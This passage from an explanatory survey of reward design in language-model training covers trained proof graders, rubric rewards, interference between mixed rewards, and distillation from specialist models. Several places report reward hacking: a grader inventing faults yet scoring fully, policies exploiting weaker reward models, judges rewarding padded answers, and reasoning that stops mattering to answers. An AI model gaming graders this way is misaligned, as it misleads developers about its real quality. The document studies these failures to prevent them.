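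*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same weakness in a grader for mathematical proofs. No simple program can mark a proof written in ordinary language, but marking one depends less on taste than many tasks do, because a step either follows or doesn't and mathematicians can usually agree on which. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader listed the faults it found and gave a score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

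This reward let the grader invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn full marks if its score was right. The team therefore had experts rate the grader's analyses and trained a second grader on these ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The first grader's reward became

reward = (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|) × (second grader's rating)

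The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. These ratings also came from the second grader, so they are weaker evidence than new ratings from experts would be.

The team then trained a policy to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the format is correct, the reward is

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |policy's own score − grader's score|) × (rating of the assessment)

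A proof that deserves 0 earns a reward of 0.24 if the policy scores it 0 and explains the faults correctly, and no reward if the policy gives it full marks. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns up to 0.62 if the policy scores it 0.5, and at most 0.50 if the policy gives it full marks. Before this training, the policy tended to mark its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. The team then had the grader analyze each new proof many times and the second grader check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof received a score of 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in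 spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

For the final test, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, graded each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, which makes the result better evidence for trained judges than agreement on a benchmark. The result applies most directly to work with faults that a careful reader can locate, such as a gap in a legal argument, and less to short stories.

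### Teaching the policy to set its own criteria

The policy can also use a judge's criteria before it answers. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B policy to write a rubric and then a response that meets it. A separate judge checked the response against both this rubric and one from the training data. Training the judge as well raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%. On three instruction-following tests, the policy averaged 57.9, compared with 54.0 for a policy that reasoned freely, with the rubric used only to compute its reward.

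Rewarding the policy only for meeting its own criteria worked almost as well, with an average of 57.2, but the criteria got worse. When another model used them to judge answers, its accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 71.3% using criteria from the untrained policy and 74.6% using criteria from a policy rewarded only on the rubrics in the training data. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) also rewards the model's chain of thought for meeting criteria the model proposed, but keeps an outside check by adding a reward for reaching the known answer.

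### Reasoning in general chat

A policy can learn to reason about open-ended requests even if its judge does not reason. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) trained 7B and 8B models on about 7,500 real user requests. Each model wrote a chain of thought and then a response, and Skywork, the preference reward model from the checklist experiments, scored only the response. The team also trained a second version of each model in the same way but without the chain of thought.

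The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three chat benchmarks. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 |
| Preference reward, no reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 |
| Preference reward, with reasoning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 |

Reasoning raised the average of the three scores by 8.2 points for this model and by 3.3 to 7.4 points for three others. Language models graded all of these tests, but a blind human evaluation on 50 WildBench prompts also favored the reasoning version of an 8B Llama model over the non-reasoning version. After training, the best model planned differently, listing the constraints in a request first, grouping related ideas, and going back to revise earlier parts of its plan.

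Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four models of about the same size that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics and similar problems. Their average scores across the three chat tests and a creative writing test ranged from 8.2 to 37.4, compared with 42.4 to 54.1 for the four models trained on chat. Learning long reasoning on checkable problems did not by itself make these models good at chat, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of mathematics because the models also differed in their other training data. Training the best of the mathematics models on chat requests raised its average from 37.4 to 40.5.

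The choice of reward model mattered more than whether the policy reasoned. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, the chat average was 35.4 with Skywork and 14.8 with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM. A newer version of Skywork raised the chat average to 39.0, but the score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7 to 47.7. None of the models did well on IFEval, which includes instructions that a one-line program could check, such as avoiding commas. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response has followed such an instruction.

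## Combining several kinds of reward in one training stage

AI developers usually want one model that can solve equations, repair programs, explain tenancy law and write stories, but no single reward suits all these tasks. Most published training pipelines therefore sort the prompts and use the strictest check available for each. A program checks the answers that can be verified automatically, and a judge grades the rest against a reference answer, a rubric or a general standard of helpfulness.

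*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a Korean model with 314 billion parameters, applies this rule even within a single subject. In mathematics, symbolic software checks answers when their format allows it, and a judge marks open-ended proofs. In scientific programming, programs have to pass tests, and a judge marks only the tasks that tests can't check.

Chen and colleagues cite a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed-form problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone.

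### Early mixtures

In 2025, DeepSeek-R1's last reinforcement learning stage combined rule-based rewards with rewards from preference models. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only near the end, to limit reward hacking.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a joint reinforcement learning stage with two kinds of reward. According to the technical notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the model earned pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. For other tasks, it critiqued its own answers against rubrics.

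NVIDIA divided the training differently in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The first stage trained the model on all the checkable tasks together. The second covered software engineering, and the third used RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and general conversation quality. NVIDIA argues that in the joint first stage every update reflects the full range of tasks, which helps prevent the model from getting worse at one while it learns another.

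### Why rewards interfere with one another

GRPO's normalization can make tiny differences in a judge's scores push the policy as hard as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives eight replies to the tenant these scores: 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.73, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.74. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is about 0.016, so the best replies have an advantage of +1.26 and the worst −1.26. In a mathematics group with four right and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1.

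Normalizing over the whole batch creates the opposite problem. Suppose the batch contains only these two groups. The training program subtracts each group's mean from its rewards, then divides the 16 differences by their overall standard deviation, about 0.354. A correct mathematics answer now gets +1.41 and the best reply to the tenant gets +0.06. The mathematics prompt has about 25 times as much influence, so the policy learns almost nothing from the legal one.

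One reward can also crowd out another within a single prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to search for evidence and write research reports, uses this formula:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The rubric has the largest weight because it measures the content of the report. But after normalization, a component's influence depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. Suppose the rubric scores run from 0.70 to 0.74, while half of the reports break the required format and score 0 for it instead of 1. Differences in rubric score then change the total reward by at most 0.02, while breaking the format lowers it by 0.2. The policy will mostly learn formatting, and the rubric won't have much effect until nearly all the reports follow the format.

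*Motif 3* uses the same property to control length. Its chat reward is 0 unless a Korean reply passes every criterion in a rubric. A passing reply then earns an amount that depends on its length in tokens:

| Length of a passing reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Under 256 | 0.5 |
| 256 to 511 | 1.0 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 or more | 1.0 |

The developers chose large steps in reward because, under group normalization, changing how replies rank controls length better than a small continuous penalty. Suppose four of eight replies fail, two pass at a suitable length and two pass but are too long. If the suitable replies get a reward of 1 and the long ones 0.95, their advantages are +1.05 and +0.95, so training reinforces both almost equally. With the rewards in the table, the advantages are +1.35 and +0.58. The drawback is that a good reply of 100 tokens gets a lower reward than the same reply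 padded to 600.

Adding more tasks also leaves fewer prompts for each task in an update. In the joint stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each update used 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists about 15 areas of training, from mathematics and chat to office work. If the areas shared the batch equally, each would get about 34 prompts. NVIDIA found that splitting the batch among so many areas diluted the training signal for each one and made them harder to balance.

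Tasks also take different amounts of time. An office task in *Motif 3* can last 45 minutes and involve 100 rounds of reading and editing files, while a chat reply takes one round. *Nemotron 3 Super* trained software engineering in its own stage because its long, slow attempts would have held up the other tasks.

Training usually starts with checkable tasks and ends with preferences, partly because of these problems. Keeping the final stage short limits how long the policy can exploit a reward model. But because preference training comes last, it can undo what the policy learned earlier, so the order alone doesn't remove the conflict.

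### DeepSeek-V4's judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) changed both the judge and how rewards are combined. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced preference reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, which reasons before it scores.

The policy itself acts as this judge, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve its answering and grading together. The company argues that this lets the judge draw on what the policy has learned about reasoning, and that the judge needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

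NVIDIA's experience suggests that a judge should become more capable as the policy does. As its policies became larger and more capable, they exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model was smaller. Judges that reason reduced the problem, but many failures remained. NVIDIA therefore trained a larger judge for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. It compares two responses and can follow principles supplied with the prompt, so developers can target a weakness in the policy without retraining the judge.

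Sharing the weights goes further than NVIDIA's approach and risks the judge missing the policy's errors. If the policy answers that a tenant has 60 days to dispute a deduction when the real limit is 30, the judge will probably mark the answer correct unless the rubric gives the right figure. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust but reports no comparison with a separate judge.

### Training specialists and merging them

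The second change in *DeepSeek-V4* was to replace the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous version. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Each specialist learned from examples in its own area, then from GRPO with its own reward. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of them in one model through on-policy distillation:

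1. The final model, called the student, writes a response to a prompt.
2. A specialist in that area, called the teacher, reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. The training program makes a token more probable if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rated it lower.

In the simplest version, the advantage of each token is

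advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or +1.10. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. A 1,000-token response therefore provides 1,000 separate signals, while GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage. The method also needs only one response per prompt, because it doesn't compare responses within a group.

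Distillation avoids the problem of different scales because the student never receives the original rewards. A judge's scores directly affect only the specialist trained on them, and the specialists then act as teachers, all of which supply probabilities. But the student can also learn a teacher's flaws. If a chat specialist has learned to raise its judge's scores by padding its answers, it will give padding a high probability, and distillation will pass this on to the student.

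*Motif 3* describes the rewards behind each specialist in unusual detail. Its reinforcement learning tasks use 13 kinds of verifier, which the developers grouped into six training runs. They did not train one policy on all 13 because the verifiers differed in speed and in how much their rewards varied, and because mixing them would have linked otherwise separate failures. A seventh specialist learned software engineering from examples.

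| Specialist | Reward or training examples |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 1 if a task-specific check passes, otherwise 0 |
| Office work | A judge compares the finished documents with a reference, in both orders: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss |
| Long documents and declining to answer | A judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong one |
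| Mathematics | Symbolic checks where possible, otherwise a judge |
| Code and science | Tests and scientific software where possible, otherwise a judge |
| Chat | A judge with a strict rubric, then the adjustment for length |
| Software engineering | Supervised fine-tuning on attempts that passed the tests |

The reward for declining to answer sets a threshold for guessing. If an answer can only be right or wrong, and the policy has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* on average, while declining earns 0.333. Guessing therefore earns more on average when *p* is above one-third. For questions about drug doses, most people would want a much higher threshold, which a developer could set by raising the reward for declining. Empty and unfinished responses earn 0, so the policy can't get the reward for declining by failing to finish.

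### How well distillation preserves the specialists' skills

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* kept the joint stage and then distilled more than ten specialists into the model over two rounds. The table's last column shows how much of the specialist's advantage over the joint-stage model carried over to the final model.

| Test | After joint stage | Specialist | Final model | Advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
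| GDPval (office and professional tasks) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 80% |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 78.4 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 72% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 117% |
| IMOAnswerBench (competition mathematics) | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

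The final model recovered most of the advantage in office work, caution and instruction following, but little on Humanity's Last Exam. According to NVIDIA, this is because a teacher can only correct what the student writes. The teacher can make a good line of reasoning more common if the student already produces it sometimes, but has nothing to reinforce if the student almost never does. In that case, the teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable because the student's text is unfamiliar to it.

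Before distillation, a brief round of fine-tuning on examples from the teachers' training made the student's responses more like the teachers'. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval with this warm-up and 35.3 without it, so distillation alone accounts for only 6.4 points of the 17.8-point improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made little difference: the student scored 26.7 with it and 26.3 without it.

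Developers disagree about how much information to take from the teacher. The simple formula uses only the token that the student wrote. Full-vocabulary distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token and minimizes

Σ (student's probability) × log(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives each 0.5. The sum is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92), or about 0.19. If training uses only the token the student wrote, the value is 0.47 in 80% of cases and −0.92 in the rest. The average is the same, but each result is noisy.

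DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it used the full vocabulary. NVIDIA tried matching either the full vocabulary or the most likely tokens and found no improvement, and some scores on agent tasks were consistently worse. NVIDIA suggests that a teacher's complete set of probabilities may mislead the student when the student has written something the teacher never would. *Motif 3* used only the written tokens, although its software supported both methods. Neither DeepSeek nor NVIDIA published figures for its comparison, so the disagreement may come from differences in their models or software.

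Another limitation is the choice of teacher. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) describes the usual method as fixed routing, in which the prompt's subject label selects one teacher and every token has equal weight. If the tenant asks for a letter that also calculates the interest owed, the label may send the prompt to the writing specialist or the mathematics specialist, but it can't send each part to the right one.

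### Pipelines from the second half of 2026

Separate specialists have become common, but developers combine them in different ways. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning followed by two stages of distillation. In each area, one teacher scores the student's tokens. The second stage starts from the model produced by the first and uses a smoothed version of the teacher's target.

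The largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters. To build it, the developers trained separate experts in search, office and other knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. They then combined the experts' parameters directly (weight merging) and fine-tuned the result on selected examples. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that weight merging often reduces performance and that distillation avoids this. The later fine-tuning in *K2-Horizon* may recover some of the lost performance, but neither report compares the two methods on the same experts.

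Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning across general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. It credits this training with helping the model combine skills and complete long tasks.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes distillation without training a specialist or running a judge. The student is given only the prompt. The teacher is the starting model with the rubric added to its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. For the tenant's question, the teacher's prompt would include the criterion that a good reply mentions the deadline, so the teacher should give a higher probability to words that introduce one. This removes the cost and delay of grading, and it avoids reducing many criteria to one number. The method depends on the starting model being able to write a better answer when given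 the rubric.

### Human evaluations of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on 30 difficult Chinese office tasks from 13 industries, including finance, education and law. The model could search the web and run commands on a computer. Human annotators compared its work with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which model produced which. They assessed whether each model completed the task, followed the instructions, produced accurate and coherent content, and laid it out well.

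V4-Pro won or tied in 63% of comparisons. It did best on completing tasks and on content. It was slightly worse than Claude at following instructions, sometimes missed formatting requirements, and was weaker at condensing long texts. DeepSeek also found much to improve in the design of V4-Pro's slides.

Having people compare the outputs blind is a strength, but they compared only 30 tasks. If each task counts once, 63% is 19 tasks, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The 63% also includes ties, so the annotators preferred V4-Pro on a smaller share of tasks. DeepSeek does not say whether the annotators worked in the relevant industries.

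The writing tests were much larger. The table shows how often V4-Pro and its competitor won, with ties making up the rest.

| Chinese writing test | Prompts | Competitor | V4-Pro wins (%) | Competitor wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday and professional writing | 3,170 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7 | 34.1 |
| Creative writing: following instructions | 2,837 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 39.4 |
| Creative writing: quality | 2,837 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5 | 22.4 |
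| Complex instructions and long exchanges | 196 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 52.0 |

The advantage over Gemini varied with the type of text. V4-Pro won 69.5% of comparisons on everyday writing, such as messages and reviews, but 54.8% on official documents. On song lyrics, it lost to Gemini at following instructions in 22 of 30 cases. DeepSeek attributes much of V4-Pro's overall lead in everyday and professional writing to Gemini's tendency to favor its default style over the user's requirements. DeepSeek describes these comparisons as internal evaluations and does not say whether people or models chose the winners, so they are weaker evidence of human preference than the office test.

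These comparisons also can't show whether the new judge made V4-Pro a better writer, because V4-Pro differs from Gemini and Claude in size, data and every stage of training. To isolate the judge's effect, DeepSeek would have to train the same writing specialist twice, once with a preference reward model and once with the rubric-guided judge, and have people compare the results. Reports on large pipelines rarely include such experiments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives scores after each stage, but the data and training method change between stages along with the reward. The clearest evidence about the effects of individual rewards therefore still comes from smaller studies, such as the medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. *K2-Horizon* could make larger tests easier, because its developers released the training data, code and model from every stage.

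## Training only on checkable tasks, and whether the skill carries over

Most of the pipelines in the previous section get some of their rewards from a judge, which a policy can learn to exploit. A simpler option is to train only on tasks that a program can check. People who trust only checkable rewards disagree about how well the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. Optimists expect that a model trained on enough checkable tasks will become a good general problem solver, which could advise the tenant or plan the gut bacterium study without training on either. Skeptics expect progress to stall where checking becomes slow, expensive or impossible.

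### The gap between producing an answer and checking it

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes about as much work as solving. Checking can also be harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

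Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it. Reference answers and rubrics help similarly because an expert does the difficult work once and the grader reuses it for every response.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that matter, and the table shows how they apply to three examples.

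| Property | Competition mathematics | Reply to the tenant | Plan for the gut bacterium study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | On the law, less on tone and detail | Mostly, once the results are known |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | With a judge, not with a lawyer | No |
| A grader can check many answers at once | Yes | With a judge, not with a lawyer | No |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Depends on the judge | Partly, because a good plan can have bad luck |
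| The check ranks answers by quality | No, only right or wrong | Yes, with a rubric | Partly |

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular ones include few tasks that could contradict the law. The law is also about tasks that developers train on directly. It doesn't cover how much training on one task helps with another, although Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on checkable tasks.

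### The case for broad transfer

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says the AI companies are mainly betting that models will learn general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, from training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a software project, with a check on the result.

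R1-Zero's increasing use of "wait" and "verify" in its reasoning is a small example of how the skill might carry over. A model that habitually checks its work might also catch a missing deadline in its reply to the tenant.

Optimists also have a reply to the objection that models need much more practice than people, about a million times more in Patel's account. They argue that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of conversations, so what matters is how quickly the model learns from the material in a conversation. If this ability keeps improving, developers may not need a way to reward good answers about tenancy law, because the model could read the relevant statute and some past cases before it replies.

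Patel reports that models can now solve longer and more ambitious problems, as programmers who use them know. This is good evidence that more training helps with coding. It is weaker evidence that the skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked automatically, because software can check much of the work in coding.

### Why repetition may matter as much as checking

Patel doubts that being checkable is enough. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. For a coding task, they can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and have an agent work on each one.

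Tasks on ordinary websites are also easy to check, because an order either went through or didn't. Yet Patel observed much slower progress on them than on coding. A thousand agents can't practice the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labor. Patel mentions other causes, including a shortage of good training data that combines text and images.

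OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement shows that computer use has since improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. This is consistent with Patel's argument, because he expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies of websites and applications.

The argument is more persuasive for tasks that no one can repeat under the same conditions, such as winning a court case, building a company or running an election campaign. Each attempt takes months or years and changes the situation for the next one. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, but a lawyer can't argue the same case 16 times before the same jury to compare opening statements.

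AI companies buy environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models would not need this training for each skill if they were close to learning as people do. Optimists can answer that general skill emerges only after practice on many different narrow tasks.

Patel also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when people use them with longer texts than they saw in training. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about text length, so his remark is weak evidence about whether a model trained on office tasks could run a business.

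Patel expects progress to continue. He thinks training on checkable tasks will make models competent enough to start real jobs, where they can learn from the work. One way to do this is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a model with a week of experience in its context serves as the teacher for the same model without that experience. This needs no automatic check, but it assumes that the model learned the right lessons from the week.

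### Which subjects gain from training on others

Cheng and colleagues tested transfer between six subjects in their Guru dataset: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They took 3,000 questions from each subject and trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on each subject alone and on all six together. They then tested every model on all six subjects.

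Models improved considerably at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless the training included those subjects. Training on all six together worked about as well as training on the tested subject alone, and sometimes better.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the starting models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so further training on almost anything could bring out that knowledge. It fits this explanation that training on other subjects raised scores more on easy programming tests such as HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench, a harder one.

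They also measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in many attempts. On AIME problems, the 7B starting model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts, so training had mainly helped the model find solutions it could already reach more often. On the logic puzzles in Zebra Puzzle, the trained models solved puzzles that the starting models failed even with many attempts. The trained 32B model also kept its lead over its starting model on AIME, which suggests that training may do more for larger models than help them use what they already know.

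The team then trained models on the full dataset of 92,000 questions. The table compares the 7B version with three others trained from the same starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL were trained mainly on mathematics, while General-Reasoner used questions from a wider range of subjects, as did the related project Nemotron-CrossThink. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Guru | General-Reasoner | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
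|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 35.8 | 39.6 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 12.6 | 15.2 |

On each of the first four tests, the best model had trained on the subject being tested. Cheng and colleagues used IFEval and LiveBench to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. On these, Guru's broader training gave the 7B model no advantage over General-Reasoner. The 32B model scored 34.3% on LiveBench, compared with 28.8% for its best competitor, but only tied on IFEval. Two tests are not enough to establish that varied training helps larger models more.

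Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. When the team trained a 7B model on a harder selection of mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% with the unfiltered set. But it scored only 73.1% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% with the unfiltered set. Choosing training problems for the best mathematics results may therefore reduce the benefit elsewhere.

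The experiment may somewhat overstate transfer, because the team kept the version of each model with the best average across all the subjects. It also covers only subjects whose answers a program or model-based verifier can check. Training on other subjects did little for logic puzzles, even though they have clear rules and exact answers. Skill at checkable tasks may carry over even less to stories or legal advice, unless the starting model's pretraining included a lot of material about them.

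### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that many were better at mathematics but were no better, or were worse, at other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept their other abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost them.

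Published models differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions that had the right answer. They trained another on the same problems using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four tests of each kind.

| Kind of test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
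|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, common sense, instructions, false claims) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper lists 60.0 as the reinforcement learning score on other reasoning, but the four test scores in that category average 51.0. About two-thirds of the gain from 30.2 to 51.0 comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where accuracy rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the same test to 68.6%. The large gains from both methods suggest that the starting model may already have been able to produce many of the correct answers, but not in the required form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points, mostly from science and code.

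Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

The relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score, so a test with a low starting score can dominate the result. The reinforcement learning model's index for non-reasoning tasks was +29.3. CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, accounts for 88% of this because the model's score on it rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced the IFEval score to 42.3%.

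The results are therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics does little harm than that it makes a model better at everything. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less, and the words it affected on mathematics problems were often logical ones such as "But" and "So". The size of the change in the model's internal activity can't be the whole explanation, though, because on non-reasoning tasks it was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and supervised fine-tuning (38.2), even though the scores differed by 32 points.

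*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found less transfer. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy rose 1.74 points on mathematics and fell 0.31 points in other subjects. The gap widened with further training and levelled off after about 600 steps, when the model had seen all the training data once. The general-chat experiment described earlier also found that models trained mainly on mathematics did worse at chat than models trained on chat requests.

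The two controlled results may differ because a base model has more to gain. Huan and colleagues' model improved by 26 points in mathematics, but some of that gain could come from learning to follow the format of a test, which would help on almost any test. A model that already follows the format can improve only by reasoning better, and the evidence that better reasoning carries over to other tasks is much weaker.

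Larger models may also forget less during training. *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others*, a blog post, reports severe forgetting in 35B models after aggressive reinforcement learning, but a loss of only about 2% of general ability in models of 122B or more. This evidence is informal and concerns forgetting, not transfer. If the finding is correct, experiments on 7B and 14B models overstate how much narrow training would damage the largest models.

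### Higher accuracy without better reasoning

An outcome reward scores only the answer, so a model trained on checkable tasks can learn to answer better without using its chain of thought. If it does, its reasoning may be no better, and the case for transfer depends on better reasoning carrying over to other tasks.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem from a collection called ReasoningGym. They cut off the model's reasoning after each token, made it answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score for a response is

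causal importance = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning, *p*ₖ is the probability of the answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*ₜ is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose the answer's final probability is 0.9. If the probability was 0.9 at every cut, the score is 0, and the reasoning made no difference. If it was 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 after that, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

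In the main experiment, with a 3B Qwen model, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason.

The team also measured whether the reasoning was clear enough for someone else to follow. They gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no calculations.

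Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well, so the reasoning contributed little to the improvement.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. One was to fine-tune the model on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. The other was to add the measures to the reward, which required no such examples and did not reduce accuracy. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning damages other abilities, but they used it as the whole training, not as a short first stage, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Neither team tested whether a model that relies more on its reasoning also transfers more to new subjects.

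Small models solving short puzzles may depend less on their reasoning than large models solving difficult problems. But higher accuracy after RLVR doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to reason better, and researchers rarely test whether it has in transfer experiments.

### How current models do at real work

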